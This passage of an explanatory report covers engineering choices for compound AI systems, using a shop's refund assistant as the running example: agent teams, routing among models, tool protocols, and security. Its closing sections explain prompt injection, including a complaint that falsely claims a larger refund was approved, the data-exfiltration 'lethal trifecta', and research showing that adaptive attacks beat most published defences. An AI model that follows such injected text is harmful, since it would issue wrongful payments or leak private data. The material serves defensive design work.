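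Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two effects. They gave every design the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and the system simply joined their outputs. The others used a central orchestrator, discussion among equals, or both. In a later version of the study, they tested 260 combinations of design, model and task set, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

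On average, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents, but the results varied enormously by task. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score:

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
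| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The extremes show why a task's structure matters more than its difficulty. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft planning almost the same complexity score. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news and regulation, another could search company filings and a third could study operations, before an orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory they could all already see, and a third to the crafting. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

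Some of the smaller differences mean little. For software faults and command-line tasks, each model attempted only 20 tasks per design. The 2.1% loss on software faults amounts to about two tasks out of 160.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their data support the trend, but the exact threshold is uncertain because it was calculated using a coefficient they could not distinguish from zero. One team design also slightly improved results on office tasks, even though a single agent already scored 62.9%. Their statistical model picked the best design in 87% of held-out test cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how well that design will perform.

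Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Web browsing is the closest match to Anthropic's research tasks, and the best team of agents gained 9.2% on it with an equal compute budget. The tests and models differ too much to attribute the whole gap between the two results to compute, but the comparison suggests that using several agents is partly a way to apply more compute to a problem. That can be worthwhile when one context can't hold all the material and the answer is valuable enough.

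Teams of agents eventually become less efficient as they grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a November 2026 study of agents that build web applications, found that token use per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose. A team of eight still used more tokens in total than a smaller team, so adding an agent is worthwhile only if the work gets done sooner or better.

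### Turning a workflow into ordinary code

When the steps of a task never change, a company can remove the model from most of them. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model write each workflow as a program once, before any customer used it. Automated checks then tested the program for security flaws, faulty syntax, failed runs and wrong answers, and the model rewrote any program that failed. In use, the program either ran without a model or called one for a narrow job with a fixed output format. Several of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, an AI company.

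They first tested the method on 400 requests in which the system had to select a function and fill in its arguments. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens, while asking a model directly took 552 tokens each time. The program therefore used fewer tokens after

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 runs,

and at 1,000 runs it had used 57 times fewer. It succeeded on 384 of the 400 requests, and the accuracy check caught the 16 failures before deployment. The saving depends on the same workflow recurring, and the accuracy check depends on having examples with known answers.

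Messier inputs still needed a model. On 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and scanning errors, a program that used only text-matching rules got 20.3% of the key fields right. A program that called a model to extract the fields got 80.0%, the same as using the model directly, and did better on the items listed in each invoice (80.4% against 74.5%). It took a median of 2.7 seconds per invoice, compared with 6.3 for the model alone, but retries raised its average to 10.3 seconds, and the slowest invoice took about three minutes.

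Trooskens and colleagues recommend ordinary code when every step has a definite answer, code with a few narrow model calls when some steps require understanding language, and agents when the system has to discover the steps itself. The rule is sensible, but they did not test it on any open-ended tasks of the last kind.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows*, reached a similar conclusion while building a system that turns news into podcasts. At first, an agent published the finished files to GitHub through a general-purpose connection with many tools, but it chose tools inconsistently and sometimes supplied the wrong arguments. Better instructions didn't fix this. The developers replaced the connection with a single tool built for publishing, which they report was more reliable, though they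 give no failure rates. They then recommend having ordinary code call the function directly. Their code already held every value the function needed, so the model had nothing to decide.

Much of the refund assistant is like this. Once a customer has logged in and selected an order, code can fetch the order and the policy, issue the refund and record the payment, which removes calls 2, 3, 5 and 6. Four model calls remain: reading the message, making the decision, writing the reply and checking it. Even if each call still receives the whole history, minus the text the removed calls would have produced, the four calls process a total of 53,000 input tokens instead of 104,000.

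Parts of the decision can also move into code. In an example from Trooskens and colleagues, a model extracts a patient's diagnosis and body measurements from a doctor's notes, and fixed rules then determine whether the insurer will pay for a drug. Similarly, the shop's model could identify whether the customer describes damage on arrival, and code could handle the deadline and the amount. The shop would have to update that code whenever its policy changed, and unusual claims would still need an employee or an agent.

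### Whether structure will last

Some of this engineering may soon become unnecessary. Developers often add steps to make up for a weakness that the next model may not have, as happened with some prompt chains once reasoning models arrived. The same may be true of agent teams. In software-repair tests by Kim and colleagues, a single agent solved about half of the tasks, and every team design did slightly worse. They also cite earlier research in which the advantage of teams shrank as models improved. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Newer models can do more alone, so fewer tasks should need a team.

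Structure takes work to build, and it can also make it harder for a company to switch to a better model later. Pan and colleagues found teams running old models alongside new ones because their prompts, workflows and tests depended on how the old models behaved.

The best reasons for structure are control, repeatability and cost, which still matter when the model is more capable. With a fixed workflow, a company knows which steps will run and can enforce a limit before a payment goes out. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study chose predefined steps largely for this kind of control. When Trooskens and colleagues repeated identical inputs, their compiled programs gave the same output every time, whereas the model did so 95% of the time even at its least random setting. Gravara and colleagues also measured cost savings with compound designs in 2026.

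Better models may even lead to more structure, because they make it easier to write and test the code that replaces model calls. The shape of the task also seems to stay important as models improve. Kim and colleagues report that their designs ranked in a consistent order on newer models that were not used to fit their statistical model.

Each side is right about a different part of the system. Steps that help a model reason, such as extra summaries, votes and specialist roles, will probably become less useful as models improve. Steps that enforce a business rule or limit an action will stay useful for longer, because their purpose doesn't depend on how well the model reasons. None of these studies compared the same deployed task with and without its hand-built steps over several generations of models, so how quickly this will happen is uncertain.

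The shop can run a small version of that test whenever it changes models. It could delete the opening summary in call 1, rerun a few hundred past requests, and leave it out if the decisions are just as good. The rule that a refund can't exceed the purchase price should stay in code even if the new model never breaks it in testing, because the check takes almost no compute and a single mistake could cost the shop money.

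## Choosing models and routing work among them

Once the shop has settled the steps of its refund assistant, it has to choose a model for each one. It can use more than one model, as many of the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed did.

Price is the obvious reason to route work among models. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) use an illustrative price list in which the most expensive model costs 25 times as much per token as the cheapest. The listed prices fall within the range that providers charged in September 2026. They argue that small models do about as well as large ones at sorting, extraction and short factual answers, but fall behind on long reasoning and ambiguous requests.

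Models with similar prices can respond at very different speeds. On a test of tool-using assistants, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that one model took 262 seconds to respond and another took 32, although the two were similar in accuracy and cost.

Models' special skills are a weaker reason to route work among them than they used to be. Li and colleagues found that different small models led in mathematics and in programming. But *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including several of the strongest from mid-2026. A single score for a model's overall ability predicted which questions it would get right almost as well as a profile of its particular strengths did.

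A contract or law may also require a company to process its data in a certain country, which rules out models that don't run there. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, for example, GPT-6.1 Terra launched in October 2026 without the option of processing data in the United Arab Emirates. Finally, a second model lets the assistant keep working when the first is down.

### Fixing a model for each step

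The simplest method is to assign the models in advance. Developers list a few candidates for each step, run past cases through the workflow with different combinations, and keep the cheapest combination that is accurate and fast enough. The shop might use a small model to read the customer's message and write the reply, and a strong one to make the decision and check the result.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Four steps with three candidates each give 81, and Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Atlas*, count 1,728 for a workflow that searches documents, answers questions and revises its answers. They found that measuring each step separately and multiplying the accuracies, a shortcut that avoids testing every combination, ranks the combinations badly. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match, was only 0.30 for a simple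 search-and-answer workflow and 0.07 for the most complex one.

Multiplication fails because one step's mistakes change the next step's input. Suppose two small models each summarise 90% of customers' messages correctly. One model's bad summaries leave out a detail, which the decision model can still find in the original message. The other model's bad summaries add invented details, which the decision model relies on. Multiplying gives both combinations the same score, but the second will produce more wrong refunds. Gravara and colleagues instead measured how the quality of each step's output affected the next step, then chained those measurements together. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.95, and on their largest workflow, trying every combination took 2.6 times as much testing as this method.

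A fixed assignment is easy to test, and its cost is easy to predict. But the shop pays for the strong model on every decision, including the many that a small model would have got right.

### Predicting the right model from the request

A router is a component that decides which model handles a given call. *RouteLLM* (2024) set out an influential way to train one for a choice between a cheap model and a strong one:

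1. The researchers gathered questions that two models had answered, with a record of which answer was better. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) puts the data at 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples.
2. They trained a predictor to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that the strong model would give the better answer.
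3. The developer sets a threshold. The router sends a question to the strong model if the probability is above the threshold, and to the cheap model otherwise.

Only one model answers each request. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per request, the strong one costs 10, and the router sends 30% of requests to the strong model, the average cost per request is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units, plus the small cost of running the router.

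How much routing saves depends on how well the router can predict which requests the cheap model will get wrong. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the strong one 99%, and the company wants 98%. If the router estimates the 90% correctly but can't identify which requests make up the other 10%, it has to send 89% of requests to the strong model to reach the target. At prices of 1 and 10 units per request, the average cost is about 9 units, a tenth less than sending every request to the strong model.

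Hard requests also tend to use more tokens. At the paper's 25-fold price difference, sending only 2% of requests to the strong model would cut costs by a factor of 17, compared with sending it every request, if all requests used the same number of tokens. If the hard 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the factor is only about 1.5. The length of the customer's message is a poor guide to difficulty, however, because a short question such as "Is this contract valid?" may need a lawyer.

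A mistake on an easy request may still be serious, so the shop could override its router with a rule that sends every refund above a certain amount to the strong model.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade waits for the cheap model's answer before deciding whether to pay for the strong one. The cheap model answers every request, and a check accepts or rejects each answer. The software uses the accepted answers and sends the rejected requests to the strong model. If the cheap model costs c₁, the strong one c₂, and the check accepts a share *a* of cheap answers, then

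expected cost = c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂.

With prices of 1 and 10 and 70% of answers accepted, the cascade costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units. This is slightly more than the router's 3.7 because requests that end up going to the strong model also incur the price of a cheap call. These requests take longer too, since the two calls run one after the other. The cascade costs less than always using the strong model as long as *a* is greater than c₁/c₂, here 10%. The formula leaves out the cost of checking answers, which matters if the check is itself a model call.

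It also leaves out whether the accepted answers are right. Suppose the cheap model answers 70 of every 100 requests correctly. The strong model gets those 70 right and 27 of the other 30, so it scores 97% on its own.

| Design | Cheap answers accepted, per 100 | Wrong answers among them | Cost per request | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | – | – | 10 | 97% |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 70 | 0 | 4 | 97% |
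| Cascade with an unreliable check | 70 | 10 | 4 | 88% |
| Cascade with a lax check | 90 | 20 | 2 | 79% |

The perfect and unreliable checks produce the same bill, but the unreliable one leads to four times as many errors. The lax check produces the lowest bill, so comparing bills alone would favor it.

Whether the cascade is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. Compared with using the strong model alone, the cascade with the unreliable check saves 6 units per request but adds 9 errors per 100 requests, so it loses money overall if an error costs more than 6 / 0.09 ≈ 67 units. If a call to the strong model costs one cent, 67 units is less than seven cents. Paying for a kettle when the shop didn't owe the customer anything would cost far more.

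A good check is often hard to build. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a small model that extracts the date, account number and total from an invoice. Code can confirm that all three fields are present and that the total is a number, but it would still accept a wrong account number. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes two alternatives, asking the model to verify its own answer and accepting an answer only if several attempts agree. Requiring agreement can't catch a mistake that the model usually makes. A business can estimate how many wrong answers get through by having an employee check a random sample of accepted answers.

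With three models, the break-even rule can mislead. In another of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, the models cost 1, 2 and 100 units, and the check on the cheapest accepts 10% of its answers, when the rule would require half. But removing the cheapest model raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units. The second model's check wrongly rejects its answers to the requests that the cheapest model had been handling, so those requests go on to the 100-unit model. Developers therefore need to compare the cost of the whole cascade with and without a given model.

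*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported the best-known early result for cascades. Model prices at the time differed by a factor of about 100, and the system matched the accuracy of the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost.

### How well routers work

Later tests have been less encouraging. Li and colleagues compared published methods and one commercial router on 10 sets of questions, giving the published methods 13 large models to choose from. The best method matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model of the 13, at 31.7% lower cost. Several others, including FrugalGPT, struggled to cut costs without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models that the researchers couldn't change.

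More elaborate training hasn't improved routers much. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that trained routers did no better, even on hard questions, than a simple lookup that finds similar past questions and checks which models got them right. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) reports that as budgets loosen, routers more often pick the most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would do as well.

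According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers score a few points above the best single model, while a perfect choice of model for each question would score roughly 20 points higher still. A router could not close all of that gap, because when many models answer a question, one will sometimes be right by chance.

In the most damaging test, Wang and colleagues at the AI company Fastino Labs ran six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions and compared each with a random router of the same average cost. The random router sent a fixed share of questions, chosen at random, to Opus 5, the most accurate model they tested, and the rest to the much cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash. No commercial router beat it. Thirteen of the 14 settings did significantly worse, by between 1.4 and 10.5 percentage points. The other roughly tied, with a router that the researchers had fitted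 to their own training data.

The commercial routers saved money compared with sending everything to Opus 5, but random choice would have saved as much and given better answers. One reason is that Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Most of the routers spread questions over many models that were worse value than these two. They also tended to choose by type of question, sending nearly all questions of one type to the same model regardless of difficulty.

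Even a router that judges difficulty well may gain little. The strong model's advantage is greatest on moderately hard questions, since both models get the easiest ones right and both often fail the hardest. Wang and colleagues built a router that sent harder questions to Opus 5, but it was no more accurate than choosing between models at random at the same cost.

Their test used single questions in English from public benchmarks, so a router fitted to one company's traffic might do better. Li and colleagues' best result shows that routing can work when models differ more in their strengths. Still, it seems clear that the shop should first look for one cheap model that is nearly as good as the best, and then buy a router only if it beats splitting the shop's own past requests randomly among models.

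### The router inside ChatGPT

The most visible router came with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a group of models. The router chose between quick answers and slower reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users complained about losing control and older models they had grown attached to, and developers complained of worse performance. Some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them.

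Goldman gives no evidence of deception, and much of the anger was about the missing models, not the routing. But the suspicion is understandable because, on a flat subscription, the provider keeps the money a cheaper model saves, while the user gets the weaker answer and may not know why.

OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the router, and it brought GPT-4o back for paying users. It also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. Altman expected most users to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

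Since then OpenAI has largely moved away from automatic switching for individual users. It removed the feature from the Free and Go plans in December 2025 and made it optional on paid plans in March 2026. According to AI Toolbox, a site about ChatGPT, the "Instant" level stopped switching to a thinking level automatically on September 14, 2026. OpenAI now says that on the Plus and Pro plans, Instant doesn't switch to a higher level for complex requests, although ChatGPT can still switch for safety.

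### Upgrades and retirements

Choosing a model is an ongoing decision. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that an advantage of a system of several models is that developers can upgrade one piece at a time. They can change the software this way, but they still need to retest the whole workflow because the new model's output becomes the next step's input.

Developers write prompts to suit a particular model, so switching to a new one can break the assistant even if the new model is better on every public test. The new model might follow the instruction "be brief" more strictly and leave the refund amount out of the customer's letter, or write dates in a format that the shop's code rejects. Some routers also need retraining before they can use a new model, as Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*.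 Routing may also need adjusting when prices change, because the point at which the strong model is worth paying for shifts.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that changed the style of its answers in ChatGPT and the API. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT on two settings and, by mistake, on a third. It corrected the mistake in early February.

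Providers eventually retire old model versions. OpenAI added GPT-5.1 to ChatGPT in November 2025 and removed it four months later, moving existing conversations to newer models. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Developers often get more time. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API unchanged.

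For the shop, a safe upgrade goes roughly like this:

1. Pin the version. The software asks for one exact version of a model, where the provider offers that, and not for a name that always points to the latest.
2. Keep a set of past refund requests with known correct outcomes, including the awkward ones.
3. When the provider announces a retirement date, run the whole workflow on those requests with each possible replacement.
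4. Revise the prompts and tool descriptions, then run the requests again.
5. Move a small share of live requests to the new model and compare the results before moving the rest. Keep the old version ready for as long as the provider offers it.

A company that uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, doesn't have to switch when the provider retires a version. It can keep running the same version on its own machines for as long as it likes, but it has to maintain those machines.

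### One model, several hosts

Most companies that use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, and the choice of host affects the results. In a talk reported by SaaStr, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, described a benchmark in which the same weights scored differently at different hosts. He attributed most of the variation to the software between the model and the customer, which can be badly configured or parse the model's tool calls incorrectly.

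In a live demonstration, Clark sent 213 tool calls to an open-weight model at one host and got errors. The errors disappeared on a second run with the same model and code at another host. This was a single demonstration by a company that sells a way around the problem, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. It does show that a model's name isn't enough to identify what a company has tested. The shop should pin the host as well, and test its backup host before an outage forces it to switch. If the shop changes models partway through a refund, the new model can't reuse the old one's prefix cache and has to process the conversation so far again.

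### Gateways and competition

Gateways make the technical part of switching very easy. Clark changed hosts by editing a saved setting. Through a gateway, a developer can try a new model the day it comes out without signing another contract or rewriting code. The gateway can also redirect calls when a host fails. But the company then depends on one more supplier, and all its prompts may pass through that supplier. Attackers have already compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program.

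Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue reached an annual rate of $140 million in July 2026, after growing 29% a month for four months. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5%, so its customers were spending at a rate of roughly $2.8 billion a year. Asplund also reports that the payments company Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10 billion. Routing has also become an ordinary feature of other products, including the code editor Cursor, the data platform Databricks and the expense-management service Ramp.

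Cheaper open-weight models have gained the most traffic. Chinese models now handle most of OpenRouter's tokens, up from about 2% of its usage in mid-2025, by Asplund's figures. By the following summer, DeepSeek's models handled about 3 trillion tokens a day and Tencent's 1.8 trillion. Asplund attributes the growth to developers moving easier tasks to these models and keeping expensive models for harder work. Because the weights are public, a company can often run a Chinese model through a hosting provider in its own country, which removes one objection to using it.

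Cheap models can handle a large share of tokens and still receive a small share of the spending. If they cost a tenth as much per token as expensive models and handle half the tokens, they receive only about 9% of the spending. The makers of expensive models can therefore lose most of the traffic on a gateway and still collect most of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching, so they probably switch models more readily than most companies.

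When a replacement model takes a lot of work to test, the existing supplier is harder to displace. A shop might need only an afternoon to replace the model that summarises messages, because the task is simple and mistakes are easy to spot, but to replace the model that decides on refunds it would have to retest every awkward past case. Price competition should therefore be strongest for simple, self-contained steps and weakest for long-running agents whose prompts and tools developers have spent months fitting to one model.

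## Connecting tools and data, and securing the connections

The shop's refund assistant needs connections to the order database, the refund policy and the payment service, whichever models the shop chooses. These connections determine what the assistant can find out, what it can do, and how much damage a mistake or an attacker can cause.

### Describing a tool and checking a request

Besides naming the tool and its inputs, a good tool description says when to use the tool and gives each input a type, such as a whole number, a date or one choice from a list. The shop might describe its refund tool like this:

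| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | issue_refund |
| Purpose | Refunds all or part of one item in an order. Use only after a decision to refund. Does not handle exchanges. |
| Order number | Text, exactly eight digits |
| Amount | Whole number of cents, greater than zero |
| Reason | One of: damaged, late, wrong item |

The model chooses tools by reading these words. Without the sentence about exchanges, a model that has no exchange tool might issue a refund when the customer wanted a new kettle.

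The types catch only malformed requests, so before the shop's software runs a refund, it should check several things in order:

1. The tool exists, and this assistant has permission to use it.
2. Every required input is present and has the right type.
3. The order belongs to the customer who is logged in.
4. The amount is no more than the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds.
5. The software has not already carried out the same request, which can happen when a slow reply makes the system try again.

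If a check fails, the software can return a specific error, such as "amount exceeds price paid", so that the model can correct its request. An error that reads only "failed" doesn't identify the problem, so the model may send the same request again.

### What a shared protocol saves

Suppose a company wants 5 AI applications to use 20 services, such as its calendar, customer records and payment system. If every application needs its own connector for every service, developers have to write up to 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25 implementations.

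A protocol doesn't save work in a small system. One assistant with three tools needs three connectors without a protocol, but using a protocol takes four implementations. The shop's developers can write three functions instead, unless other applications will use the same tools or a supplier already offers them through a protocol.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used protocol for tools. A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server. The AI application requests a list of tools from the server, gives their descriptions to the model, and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. In an example from *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), an application calls a server's "search" tool with the query "otters".

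The July 2026 version made servers easier to run. Previously, an application had to open a session, and its later requests had to reach a machine with access to that session's details. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it.

Some other changes affect security. Each request now includes the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main body of the message, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the request. The shop could use this to prevent its product-search assistant from using the refund tool. The header doesn't contain the refund amount, so the refund service still has to check the amount. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a user's confirmation, and the application then repeats the call with that input attached.

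The protocol doesn't specify who may use which tool. According to Soria Parra and Delimarsky, developers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

### MCP's governance and use

Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, which also oversees the Kubernetes and PyTorch software projects. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025.

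Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems often download the same package every time they rebuild a program. Tool calls are more direct evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026. But the January number is unpublished, OpenAI was making connected tools easier to find during the same period, and one request can set off several calls.

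MCP has grown despite doubts about whether agents need it. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls that interest faded once developers saw that an agent with a command line and internet access could do most of the same work more flexibly. Willison has since returned to MCP because an agent with that much access is risky and needs a strong model, while MCP tools are easier to audit and control. MCP tools are clearly better for a refund, because the assistant needs only three known operations and a command line would give it thousands.

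### Passing work between agents

The Agent2Agent Protocol, or A2A, lets one agent give work to another that a different company may have built. Suppose the shop wants to recover the cost of the cracked kettle from its courier, which runs a claims agent. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes the procedure, which in this case would go as follows:

1. The shop's agent fetches the courier's "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists what the claims agent can do and how to log in.
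2. The shop's agent logs in and sends a message with the delivery number and a description of the damage.
3. The claims agent opens a task and gives it an identifier.
4. If the claims agent needs a photograph, it marks the task "input required", and work pauses until the shop supplies one.
5. The claims agent marks the task completed, failed or rejected, and returns any result, such as a claim document.

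The shop's agent sees only what the claims agent returns. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* treats this as the main difference between A2A and MCP. An MCP tool performs a particular operation on described inputs, whereas an A2A agent takes on a piece of work and keeps its tools, memory and plan private. The courier may want that privacy, but it leaves the shop with little to inspect when a claim goes wrong.

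Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and lists built-in support in Google, Amazon and Microsoft's cloud services. But support doesn't mean regular use. According to a caption in Rijo's article, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A.

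Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A to connect three specialist agents to its internal assistant. In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon's team reports that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for someone else to check the answer. The missing identity matters for security because without it an agent can't limit its answer to what that person may see. Despite these gaps, the team would choose A2A again.

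### When there are too many tools

Connecting tools is now so easy that their descriptions can fill much of the context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. If the refund assistant included all these descriptions in each of its eight calls, it would process about 440,000 more input tokens, over four times the 104,000 it processes now.

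A prefix cache would reduce the computation needed for the repeated text if the descriptions come in the same order each time. The July version of MCP therefore has servers list their tools in a fixed order. But caching doesn't shorten the context, and the model still has to choose among many tools with similar descriptions.

One remedy is to let the model search for tools. The context starts with a search tool and perhaps a few commonly used tools, and the software adds another tool's full description only when a search finds it. Anthropic reported that this cut the tokens used for tool descriptions by about 85%. On its internal tests with large sets of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. The stronger model gained less, so the effect on accuracy may be even smaller for current models. Searching also adds a step, and the search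 may miss a badly described tool.

Another remedy is to have the model write a short program that calls the tools. Suppose a manager asks which of last month's 1,000 orders arrived late. With ordinary tool calls, all the order records pass through the model's context. A program can fetch the records, compare the dates and return only the late orders. Anthropic found that this method reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. But the company then has to run code written by the model, which requires an isolated environment.

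The refund assistant needs neither remedy, because its three tool descriptions take up little context. Its developers should not connect more tools just because they might be useful one day, since unused tools take up context and give an attacker more tools to exploit.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection occurs when a system fetches or receives text as data and the model treats it as an instruction. The text might be in a web page, an email, a document or a tool result. For example, a customer's complaint could contain a sentence telling the assistant that the shop has already approved a larger refund.

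This is possible because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. The developer's rules, the customer's message and the order record are all tokens in one context. Developers can label the customer's message as untrusted, and training makes models more likely to follow the label, but nothing in the model strictly enforces it. Databases had a similar problem when programs mixed users' text into commands. Programs can avoid this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equally reliable separation, because the same process interprets all their input.

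An injected instruction can also affect a single completion, but the result is only a misleading text. In a compound system, the model's output can trigger a payment or send a file. Injection also differs from ordinary error because attackers adapt. If one wording fails, they can try another, so an average success rate is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker.

Willison's 2025 essay *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* identified the most dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the assistant to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft. For example, an assistant that reads no outside text never receives the attacker's instructions, and one that can't send anything out can't pass on the private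 files it reads.

The channel can be something as ordinary as a web search, which can carry information in its query. A link or an image address can also carry information if the user's software opens it automatically. An employee who connects an email tool, a file store and a web browser to the same assistant may create all three conditions by accident, without writing any code.

The refund assistant meets all three conditions. It reads the order record, receives text from the customer and sends a reply. It can also do harm without leaking anything, because it can issue payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this risk by broadening the third condition to include any action that changes something. The rule allows an agent to meet at most two of the three conditions in one session unless a person supervises it. This is a useful starting point for a design review, but even an agent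 with no access to private data can do harm if it reads untrusted text and can delete files.

### Filters and better-trained models

Filters and training restrict the user least. A company can train its model to ignore instructions in fetched text, or add a second model that screens the text for attacks. Both leave the assistant's abilities intact, though a filter occasionally blocks a harmless message.

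Defences against prompt injection have a poor record against skilled attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

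Models have become more resistant to attack. In late 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its safeguards for web browsing, and cautioned that even this rate is a meaningful risk. The two results come from different models, defences and attackers, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress. Still, they suggest using filters to make successful attacks rarer and other measures to limit what those attacks can do.

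### Least privilege

Under least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. A lookup tool can read orders but not change them. An assistant answering a customer's question can open only that customer's records.

A limit on refunds has to be in code or in the payment credential itself, so that the system can't issue a large refund whatever the model has read. If the limit is only in the prompt, an attacker's text may override it.

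Narrow access makes an assistant less flexible. It can't deal with an unusual request that a trusted employee would handle in a minute, and someone has to define, review and update its permissions. Broad access is therefore tempting in early experiments, and it often stays in place after an experiment becomes a product.

### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

Another defence is to decide on the steps before any model reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that does this with two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a program. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but can't call tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any action that would break a rule,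 such as sending a private file to an address found in an email.

On AgentDojo, a test set of office, banking and travel tasks that includes attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without the defence. That is a modest loss for much stronger protection, but CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens, and somebody has to write its rules. It works least well when the right next step depends on a document's contents. For example, it can't plan how to carry out "do whatever this email asks" without reading the email.

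Separation also doesn't ensure that the extracted values are correct. If a document contains a false bank account number, the second model may copy it, so the company still needs to check important values against a source it trusts.

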